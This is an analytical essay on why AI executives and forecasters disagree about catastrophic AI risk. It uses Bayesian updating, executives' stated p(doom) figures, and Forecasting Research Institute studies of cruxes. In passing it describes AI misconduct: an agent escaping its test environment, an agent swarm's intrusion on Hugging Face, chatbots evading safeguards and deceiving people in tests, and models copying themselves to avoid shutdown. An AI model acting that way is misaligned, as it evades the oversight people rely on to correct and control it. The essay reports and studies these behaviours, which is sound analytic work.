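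Jern and colleagues apply this to a well-known 1979 experiment. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Supporters became more convinced of deterrence and opponents less. In one possible explanation, Alice gives deterrence an 80% chance but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts believe in it. Bob gives deterrence a 20% chance but thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts believe in it. Both assume that a study gets the right answer 90% of the time if the experts are right and 50% if they are wrong.

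With these assumptions, two conflicting studies are nearly three times as likely if the experts are wrong as if they are right. Alice and Bob each think the experts probably disagree with them, so the conflicting studies make each more confident in their own view. Bayes' rule raises Alice's estimate from 80% to 87.7% and lowers Bob's from 20% to 12.3%. Jern and colleagues claim only that this explanation is possible, since nobody recorded what the participants assumed about experts.

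Another of their cases is closer to AI. In a 1991 study by Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more confident that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became more confident that it is not. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns in any plant and judged a plant's safety by how well it contained them, while opponents may have thought that a safe plant would not break down at all.

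Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment and engineers stop it within an hour. An optimistic developer starts with a 5% estimate that the danger is real. It thinks a contained escape has a 60% chance if the danger is not real, because safeguards work, and a 30% chance if it is. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so its estimate falls to 2.6%. A worried developer starts at 20% and thinks a contained escape has a 10% chance if the danger is not real and a 40% chance if it is. Its ratio is 4, so its estimate rises to 50%. Executives drew similarly opposed lessons from a real intrusion in July 2026. A warning shot that does limited harm may thus make the most optimistic developer more optimistic.

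When Jern and colleagues generated thousands of random sets of beliefs with a suitable third factor, the two simulated people moved further apart in 5% to 12% of trials. They also asked 417 people to diagnose an imaginary patient from contradictory test results. Among participants reminded that the two tests could not both be accurate, 43% grew surer when their background information made that the rational response, compared with 22% in a control group. Without the reminder, the most common response in the same condition was to become less sure, so many people did not follow the rational pattern. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) add in *Diverging Opinions* that such disagreements persist even when they are commonly known.

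Rational developers can update in opposite directions on the same evidence, but there is a limit to what this can justify. According to *Rational Polarization*, the standard Bayesian assumptions require a person's current estimate to equal the average of the estimates they might rationally hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. A rational person therefore cannot predict which way the evidence will move them on average. The optimistic developer in the example meets this requirement. If a contained escape lowers its estimate to 2.6%, the absence of one must raise it to 8.4%, and the weighted average is its current estimate of 5%. A developer that would become calmer after both an incident and a quiet year violates the requirement, whatever it believes about safeguards. The simplest way to check is to ask developers beforehand what they would conclude from each possible result.

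*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) examines how people change their minds, using 3,051 posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion and award a badge to anyone who succeeds. The researchers used a language model to sort the replies by tactic, then measured which tactics were associated with a badge. Conceding a point had the strongest positive association (a regression coefficient of +0.86), followed by showing empathy (+0.39). Challenging the other person's assumptions (−0.37) and using logic and evidence (−0.16) had negative associations.

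The last of these findings is weak. Its p-value is 0.029, and if none of the ten tactics had any effect, at least one would reach that level by chance about a quarter of the time. The researchers also warn that the language model may have labelled a reply as using evidence when it only mentioned some. In addition, forum members who ask to be persuaded are not much like chief executives who answer to shareholders. Still, the findings fit the researchers' explanation that attacking someone's reasoning brings up the background beliefs on which the two sides differ most, while a concession may first bring some of those beliefs closer together. Developers might therefore have to agree on what a test measures before they argue about its results.

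### Commercial interest

So far we have assumed that both developers are trying to find the truth. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, call a disagreement honest if both sides respect each other's relevant abilities and each states its best estimate of the truth. They conclude that typical disagreements fail this standard, although few of the people involved are knowingly lying. Most people assume that they reason better than others. In one survey, 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and in another, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field. Yet people readily criticise self-serving beliefs in others, so they fail to meet a standard they themselves endorse.

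Cowen and Hanson think that self-deception hides this from them, and that it can benefit them. The best salesmen believe in their product, whether it is good or bad. Likewise, a chief executive who has to raise billions of dollars for a new model may do better by sincerely believing that the model is safe.

A bias in weighing evidence is enough to drive two developers' risk estimates apart. Suppose both start at 5% and see ten independent findings, five alarming ones with a likelihood ratio of 5 and five reassuring ones with a ratio of 1/5. The findings cancel out, so an unbiased reader stays at 5%. One developer gives the reassuring findings full weight but the alarming ones only half, by using the square root of each ratio, and ends at 0.1%. The other does the reverse and ends at 75%. Neither has ignored any finding or lied, and sharing more evidence of the same mixed kind would move them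 further apart.

Commercial interest might instead affect only what an executive says, as when the developer in the earlier example hid an alarm to reassure investors. New evidence can still raise the executive's private estimate and lead the company to pause, even if the public figure stays the same. Confidential talks, or a regulator that can demand internal documents, might reveal a hidden estimate, but they would do little about a sincere belief that commercial interest has already shaped. A better check on such a belief is to have each developer write down its likelihood ratios before anyone runs the test.

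Rivals can also look at what a company does. In *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, a survey of mathematical models of how people influence one another, Mossel and Tamuz (2014) note that economists usually assume people learn from each other's actions, because actions such as a trader's bid are costly to manipulate. By that reasoning, a company that delays a valuable AI model reveals more about its risk estimate than one that publishes an essay. But the company may have delayed for another reason, such as a shortage of chips. Mossel and Tamuz also warn that mathematical models of this kind "have very limited implication towards real life".

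Warnings, like reassurances, can serve a company's commercial interests. A company that says its next model could be catastrophically dangerous is also telling investors that the model will be powerful. Warnings can also encourage rules that would burden competitors, and they may attract researchers who care about safety and customers who want a cautious supplier. But the fact that a rival profits from its estimate doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

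Shared evidence makes motives less important. If developer B can examine developer A's test for itself, A's reasons for publishing the result do not matter to B. But motives still affect which tests a company runs.

Cowen and Hanson also argue that a company with many irrational employees can make rational official statements if a truth-seeking chief executive treats the employees' reports as data and corrects for their biases. Two such companies with a common prior would not knowingly disagree. Few real companies fit this description, because investors and boards tend to choose leaders who believe in the business.

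### Whether rational agents may have different priors

The sincere disagreements above count as rational only if perfectly rational agents may start from different priors. Economists and philosophers disagree about this, and Cowen and Hanson describe the two extreme positions. Aumann and the economist John Harsanyi hold that differences in belief should come only from differences in information. On this view, it would be disturbing if the verdicts of two jurors who had heard the same evidence depended on personal traits unrelated to the crime. The other extreme is the view that a prior is like a taste, which nobody has to justify.

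Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that preferences are personal but nearly always assume common priors. The standard theory of rational choice, which the statistician Leonard Savage developed, derives both preferences and probabilities separately for each person. The usual defence of common priors is that people in the same world learn from the same experience and so come to agree. Acemoglu and colleagues wrote their paper partly to test that defence, and their results weaken it.

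*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in arguing that dropping the assumption of common priors does not make every belief rational. The constant ratio of odds in the first table, for example, is a firm prediction that holds without a common prior. Cowen and Hanson point out that if two people disagree purely because of their priors, each knows exactly what the other would conclude from any piece of information. If developers cannot predict how their rivals will respond to a test result that both will see, something besides their priors must be keeping them apart.

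Hanson argues against differing priors by considering where they come from. Some process gave each person their prior, and a rational person should have beliefs about that process too. Hanson calls these beliefs a pre-prior. If Mary thinks nature was just as likely to have given her John's prior and John hers, Hanson argues, she has no reason to favor her own, and the two priors should be the same. The same follows if both think the chance of receiving each prior had nothing to do with the fact in dispute.

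Aaronson argues that common objections to Aumann's theorem, such as that people interpret words differently or weigh evidence by different criteria, amount to denying the common prior, because a common prior would already include shared probabilities for every interpretation and every way of weighing evidence. He then asks what caused the priors to differ. If the answer is a different career or a different kindergarten teacher, then the two people had the same prior before that influence and now differ only in what they have experienced since. Any difference that experience doesn't explain would have to lie in their DNA. Cowen and Hanson doubt that DNA could explain much, since people can have detailed opinions on far more topics than it has room to encode. It could, however, encode a general tendency to think that one reasons better than others.

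The argument has some force for AI executives, because people who thought AI very dangerous were more likely than others to join a company founded on that worry. An executive who suspects they would hold a rival's estimate if they had taken the rival's job has a reason to trust their own estimate less. The argument fails if the cause of the difference is connected to the truth. If one executive has spent ten years studying how models fail and the other has not, their estimates differ because one has more information, and the less experienced one should make most of the adjustment.

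Even executives who accepted the argument would not know which common prior to adopt. If A, at 20%, and B, at 0.1%, average their probabilities, both get about 10%. If they take the geometric mean of their odds, both get about 1.6%. Only the first figure is above the illustrative 5% threshold, so two developers who had agreed to give up their separate priors could still disagree about whether to pause.

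## What AI executives said about the risk, 2023 to mid-2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. By then the leaders of the largest developers had been giving their views of the danger from AI for three years.

The executives' broadest agreement was a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed. IT Brew (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not, although his fellow Turing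 Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did. Meta's executives did not sign either. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

One aim of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was to "create common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. A public list of names does this quite well, but Aumann's theorem requires common knowledge of the signatories' probabilities. A signature shows only that someone considers the risk likely enough to be a priority, so people with estimates of 1% and 25% could both sign without learning each other's figure.

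The sentence also didn't mention a pause. Musk had backed a letter earlier in 2023 that called for a six-month halt, and Altman had criticised the letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023). Leaders who disagreed about a pause could therefore still sign the statement.

Executives gave probabilities in interviews, usually when asked about "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or does something nearly as bad.

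| Speaker and present post | Date | Figure or words | Event | Time span | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | October 2023 | 10–25% | something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | none | The Logan Bartlett Show |
| | September 2025 | 25% | things going "really, really badly" | none | Axios AI+ DC Summit |
| Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX and founder of xAI | 2024 | "about 10% or 20%" | AI ending humanity | none | Abundance Summit |
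| | October 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | none | investment conference, Riyadh |
| | March 2025 | 20%, "maybe 10%" | humanity's annihilation | 5 to 10 years | interview with Senator Ted Cruz |
| Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind (its chief executive until 2026) and Alphabet's chief scientist | early 2024 | "non-zero", no figure | p(doom) | none | Hard Fork podcast |
| | mid-2025 | "probably non-negligible", no figure | civilisation destroying itself | none | Lex Fridman Podcast |
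| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet at the time | June 2025 | risk "pretty high", but optimistic | AI destroying civilisation | none | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | 2015 | "probably the greatest threat" | end of humanity | none | essay |
| | May 2023 | a "global priority" | extinction | none | joint statement |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs (formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) | undated | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom) | none | remark quoted in September 2026 |

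The table does not include Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, or the Chinese developers. Their statements in a Reuters round-up published by TimesLIVE were made in the debate after the intrusion, so they don't show what these people thought before it. But Huang and Amodei were already quarrelling in public by August 2025, when Lichtenberg (2025) reported on it in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*.

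### Whether anyone's estimate moved

Amodei put the risk at 10–25% in 2023 (NewsBusters, *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher*) and at 25% in 2025 (Axios, *Amodei on AI*). If he believed 10% in 2023, his odds rose from 1:9 to 1:3, and if he already believed 25%, they did not change. Assuming he meant the same event both times, everything he learned in those two years had a combined likelihood ratio of between 1 and 3, which is less than the ratio of 5 for the single test result in the first section's example.

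His tone and policy changed more than his risk estimate. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage without prompt intervention, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. At Davos that month he told an audience that people could address the risk if they worked together, according to the World Economic Forum. By September he wanted the industry to slow down. This fits his own explanation that extra time had become more useful.

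Musk put the risk at roughly 10% or 20% at a summit in 2024, as TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* recounts, and gave the same range that October. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) pointed out that he was raising billions of dollars for his own AI company at the time. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* gives his answer to Cruz, the only one in the table with a time span. In July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model, Musk said that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. In two years he had gone from backing a halt to competing at the frontier. His public estimate stayed within the same range from 2024 on, so it explains little of that change.

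Hassabis has refused each time to put a number on the risk. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he said in early 2024 that giving a probability was nonsense, because Hinton and LeCun's disagreement showed that nobody knew. He hoped to have a better answer in five years. In mid-2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he said that a figure would imply precision that does not exist. But he now called the risk "probably non-negligible" as well as non-zero, and wanted perhaps ten times as much research into defining and reducing it. Even so, he told WIRED that present systems did not justify a pause, according to Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society*.

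An executive's risk estimate can be rational even if it stays the same while models improve quickly. Someone who expected in 2023 that models would soon write good software learns little about the danger when they do, because their estimate already accounted for that progress. Alarming and reassuring findings may also have cancelled out. But an executive may instead be repeating a familiar figure from one interview to the next, and a listener cannot tell this apart from careful updating.

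### How far the figures can be compared

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" means human extinction to some speakers, and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others. Converting two estimates to the same definition can reverse their order. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) treated Amodei's 10–25% as similar to Musk's 20%, but Amodei was describing a civilisation-scale catastrophe, while Musk was telling Cruz the chance of human annihilation. If one in five of Amodei's catastrophes would kill everyone, his 25% implies a 5% risk of extinction, well below Musk's figure. Reporters can add to the confusion, as when NewsBusters quoted Amodei accurately but ran the story under a headline about a one-in-four chance of destroying humans.

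The time span of an estimate matters as much. If the 20% that Musk gave for up to ten years applied to every decade, the probability would reach about 81% by 2100. But he may think the danger is concentrated in the years when AI overtakes people, which would make the figure for the century much lower. In September 2026, Huang said there was a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030, which is compatible with even a high estimate for 2050.

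Some answers also depend on how the speaker expects people to respond to the danger. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*), Sundar Pichai called the underlying risk "pretty high" but argued that if it really were high, humanity would unite to reduce it. Suppose two people both think there is a 40% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe if nobody responded. One thinks a response would succeed nine times in ten, and the other thinks four times in ten. Their overall estimates are 4% and 24%, although they agree about the technology.

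LeCun gave no number in his comparison, and he called any guess a wild one. If a listener puts the chance of a nuclear holocaust this century at 1%, "a lot less likely" might mean 0.1%. A developer with that prior would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 53 to reach the illustrative 5% threshold for a pause. If the listener puts the chance at 10%, the phrase could mean 1%, and a ratio of about 5 would be enough. Hassabis's "non-negligible" is just as hard to use, since it could describe 2% or 30%.

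### Describing the risk without a single probability

Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that part of the problem is asking for a probability at all. He asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. A reasonable probability of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. But the die could have as few as one star or as many as four.

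Lohn recommends a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. In it, belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, here 1/6, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it, here 4/6. The gap between the two measures ignorance. Lohn writes each person's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. A probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two, which leaves ignorance out.

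In one study, a sceptical group put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. Lohn constructs a pair of views that would produce those figures, showing how two people can give very different probabilities without disagreeing about the evidence for danger.

| Group | Belief in catastrophe | Certainty of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
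| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Worried | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

The groups' probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but in this construction their Belief is the same. They disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is and how much remains unknown. Lohn thinks the real groups probably differed in Belief too, but nobody asked the questions needed to measure the difference.

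However, the framework does not settle what a developer should do. With a 5% threshold for a pause, neither group would stop if the threshold applied to Belief, both would if it applied to Plausibility, and only the worried group would if it applied to probability. The choice of measure could be as contentious as the original estimates. The conversion formula also gives strange results when there is no evidence against a claim. A person with a Belief of 0.1% and 99.9% ignorance would get a probability of 100%.

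Combining several people's views is also difficult because the result depends on the method. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If both instead assign it to no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. These rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For people who have read the same material, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging, which would give about 17% if neither expert admits any ignorance. Averaging suits AI executives better because so much of what they know is public. Lohn acknowledges that the wide variation between methods is an important shortcoming, and that Belief may be no easier to estimate accurately than probability.

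Stated probabilities are still worth using because Bayes' rule requires them, a decision about pausing requires something to weigh against the downsides, and forecasters have far more practice at calibrating them. Probabilities can also reflect ignorance, since people can say how far they expect new evidence to change their estimates. Lohn himself recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities but also ask experts how certain they are that the catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it will not. The answers would help identify which executives more evidence could persuade, because a low estimate based on ignorance is easier to shift than an equally low one based on a firm case against the danger.

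### The evidence they shared

By mid-2026 the executives had all seen models improve quickly. Pichai said in 2025 that each new mid-sized Google model matched the previous generation's largest, although models still made trivial mistakes. US models later became so good at hacking that China's state security minister named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to the country's critical infrastructure.

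The executives could also draw on published safety tests and reports of misuse. In June 2025 Anthropic released a study in which chatbots in fictional scenarios evaded safeguards, deceived people and tried to steal corporate secrets. Lohn cites evidence that models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and a study in which models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about thirty organisations.

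A sceptic can accept all of these findings without becoming much more worried. The corporate secrets were fictional, and the simulated crises imitated the two-sided Cold War of 1958 to 1962. People directed the hacking campaign, and it harmed far fewer people than a catastrophe would. Lohn notes that experts still do not know when a model would choose to deceive or how far leaders would defer to its advice in a real crisis. Anyone who doubts that behaviour seen in tests would easily lead to a catastrophe will give this kind of evidence a likelihood ratio close to 1.

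The previous section gave three reasons why shared evidence might fail to bring estimates together: different priors, different readings of the same finding, and commercial interest. Different priors fit this record best. Musk stayed at 10–20% and Amodei stayed within his 2023 range. If the executives had mainly been reading the same findings in opposite ways, each new finding should have made the worried ones more worried and widened the gap. They seem instead to have started far apart and then seen evidence that few of them thought decisive. This is not conclusive, because Amodei's range is wide enough to hide a threefold rise in his odds, and there is no comparable series of figures from LeCun or Zuckerberg. Pichai also clearly reads the evidence differently, because he expects bad news to prompt a response that lowers the risk.

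Commercial interest probably affects how executives talk about risk, but it doesn't explain the spread in their views well. Musk and Amodei both need investors and both warn of disaster, while Huang, whose company sells chips to AI developers, dismisses the danger. CBS News reported that some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the risks to help Anthropic's business. He replies that some of his claims can already be checked. Commercial interest is less able to explain Altman's 2015 essay, because he wrote it before OpenAI had a product to sell.

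The record is thinnest for the developers whose doubts matter most to a pause. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers may not be advanced enough to see the risks that American companies with far more computing power report. If he is right, the disagreement comes partly from a difference in information, which American companies could reduce by sharing their results. But without a numerical risk estimate from Xu or Zuckerberg, nobody can calculate how strong those results would have to be to change their minds.

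## Experiments that tried to make forecasters agree about AI risk

Executives' public statements are poor evidence of whether shared information changes risk estimates, because they rarely define the catastrophe they mean or explain what changed their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has run two studies that avoid both problems. It put the same precisely worded questions to people with very different risk estimates, had them argue for weeks or months, and recorded their answers.

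### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions, and the rest were experts in fields related to the threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives both to predict accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's predictions.

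The two groups still finished far apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of human extinction from AI, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' extinction estimate was about eight times as high. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI.

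The groups often agreed about what AI would do in the near future. Experts expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. That five-year gap seems too small to explain why their estimates of the odds of extinction differed eightfold.

Some readers thought a better experiment would have produced more agreement. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never heard the arguments for AI risk and could not absorb them in a couple of months alongside a dozen other questions. One participant had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and another said discussion declined as the tournament went on.

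### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The institute designed a second study partly to test these criticisms. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The study had only 22 participants, whom the researchers picked for their disagreement.

Eleven were sceptics, who had each put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. The institute began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

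Every participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and most attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Both groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might resolve their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

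| Group | When | Median | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% | 3% |
| Sceptics | end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% | 2% |
| Concerned | start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% | 65% |
| Concerned | end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% | 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The ratio of the concerned group's median odds to the sceptics' fell from about 333 to about 208. If both groups had interpreted the evidence in the same way, that ratio would not have changed, so the discussion and the news of those two months affected them somewhat differently.

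Nearly all of the narrowing in percentage points came from the concerned group, in which six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Only some of this was due to persuasion. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and the sixth gave no reason. The project had no comparison group of forecasters who followed the news without talking to opponents, so nobody can separate the effect of persuasion exactly from the effect of the news.

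Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed an estimate only to correct a typing error. Their median rose slightly and their mean fell slightly, so there is no clear sign that eight weeks of argument made them more worried.

The two groups also disagreed about disasters that some people might survive. The researchers asked for the probability that, at some point before 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The concerned group's odds were about 47 times the sceptics', a much smaller ratio than for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points was wider.

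### How the researchers measured a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's risk estimate. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, most of them about events that could happen by 2030. Every two weeks the researchers turned about eleven of the most promising ideas into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each. The researchers later rewrote the best ones as more rigorous questions that took about an hour each. The final set had 33 short questions and four long ones.

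For each question, a forecaster gave the probability *c* that the event would happen, and the risk estimate *s* that they would hold if it did. The researchers already had the forecaster's current risk estimate *r*, so they could work out the estimate the forecaster should hold if the event did not happen:

estimate if the event does not happen = (r − c × s) / (1 − c)

In their example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and says this would raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate should fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

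The next step was to calculate how much Alice should expect to learn from the answer, which the researchers called its value of information. They scored changes on a logarithmic scale because they thought that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%. With logarithms to base 10, moving from an estimate of *r* to a new estimate of *n* is worth

n × log(n/r) + (1 − n) × log((1 − n)/(1 − r))

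This comes to 0.0080 for Alice if the event happens and 0.0027 if it does not. Weighting these by her probabilities of 35% and 65% gives the question a value of 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.217 to her on the same scale, so the question is worth about 2% as much.

For someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, even the crystal ball is worth only 0.0034, about one seventieth of its value to someone at 25%. A person who is nearly sure of the answer expects to learn little from hearing it. The researchers therefore compared cruxes by the share of the crystal ball's value each captured. For each participant's own best question, the median share was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

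In both groups, the median member expected to learn nothing about AI risk from the answers to some often-debated questions. These included whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, whether AI systems alone would write successful apps and academic review articles, and whether the US government would require tests before deployment. More than half of each group saw little connection between economic growth and AI risk.

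### What would have moved the sceptics

The table shows some of the questions, all about events by 2030. Each figure is a group's median, and the medians in the same row may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned) | Chance it happens (sceptics) | Risk estimate if it happens (concerned) | Risk estimate if it happens (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
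| AI kills large numbers of people in two separate events, more in the later one | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |
| The median superforecaster gives at least a 5% risk of extinction from AI | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
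| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| An enforced international pause in AI research lasts at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 0.09% |

No event on the full list would have raised the median sceptic's estimate above about 1.5%. Two lethal incidents of growing size would have raised it from 0.1% to 1.3%. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 13, far short of the roughly 53 needed to reach the illustrative 5% threshold. If the most optimistic developer reasons like the median sceptic, its estimate would stay below 5% even after an AI system had twice killed large numbers of people.

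Several events together might be enough. If the lethal incidents and the evaluators' finding were independent, their ratios of 13 and 10 would multiply to 130, moving a sceptic from 0.1% to about 12%. They probably aren't independent, since an AI system that kills people is likely to have the kind of capabilities the evaluators found. The researchers did not ask for estimates conditional on more than one event, so we don't know from this study how a sceptic would respond to several.

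The concerned group's answers show why a warning shot may not raise everyone's risk estimates. On the hour-long version of the question about lethal incidents, their median estimate after the incidents was 17%, down from a starting estimate of 25%. On the ten-minute version it was 37%. The researchers believe that most participants considered what else an event might reveal about the world in 2030. A world that had suffered two such incidents might also have responded to them.

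The same caution applies to the figures for a pause. The concerned group would have cut its estimate from 25% to 9% on learning of an enforced international pause, but a world that could agree on one would probably be managing AI better in other ways too. The sceptics' estimate would have barely changed, because they saw so little risk for a pause to remove.

Each group's most valuable question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, these people were other superforecasters, and for concerned participants they were alignment researchers. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the result would not affect their own estimate at all. One of them wrote that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

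The participants knew each other's estimates and the reasons for them, but the sceptics, unlike the agents in Aumann's theorem, largely treated the concerned group's figures as uninformative. The concerned group was more willing to learn from the other side, since its median estimate would have changed if superforecasters had become more worried. If sceptical developers respond the same way, a statement from Amodei or Hinton will do little to persuade them, but a change of mind by someone they regard as a fellow sceptic might.

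### The crux that promised most convergence

A question may be informative to both sides without bringing them closer together. The researchers therefore also calculated how much the answer to each question would reduce the disagreement within each of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. In one of its two versions, it was the most promising question for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next best, whether an AI would write and deploy better AI software without permission, was the most promising for seven.

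The researchers illustrate the effect with a typical pair, to whom they gave the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current risk estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate with the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate without it | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To average the two possible gaps, the researchers put the probability of the finding at 22%, based on the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds. On their logarithmic measure, the answer should then remove 5.35% of the disagreement. They describe this as 1.2 of the 22.7 points, but they got that figure by taking 5.35% of 22.7. Averaging the gaps of 30.3 and 19.2 points directly, weighted by the same probability, gives 21.7, a reduction of about one point. Either way, more than 21 points of disagreement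 would remain.

Yael's and Blake's estimates would move closer only if METR did not find the feared capabilities. Yael's estimate would then fall a little, because several more years of progress would have passed without them. If METR did find them, Yael's estimate would rise much more than Blake's, and the gap would widen by nearly eight points.

If Blake and Yael agreed that the finding had a 31.5% chance, the average gap between their estimates afterwards would still be 22.7 points, since neither estimate should move on average. The expected convergence comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely the finding is.

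This also explains why good cruxes are rare. In the researchers' example of a nearly perfect crux, Alice and Bob both believe that AI will almost certainly cause extinction if it produces explosive economic growth by 2030, and almost certainly will not otherwise. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so their whole disagreement is about an event they will soon be able to observe. Most real pairs in the study were more like Blake and Yael, who would still be about 19 points apart if the finding never came.

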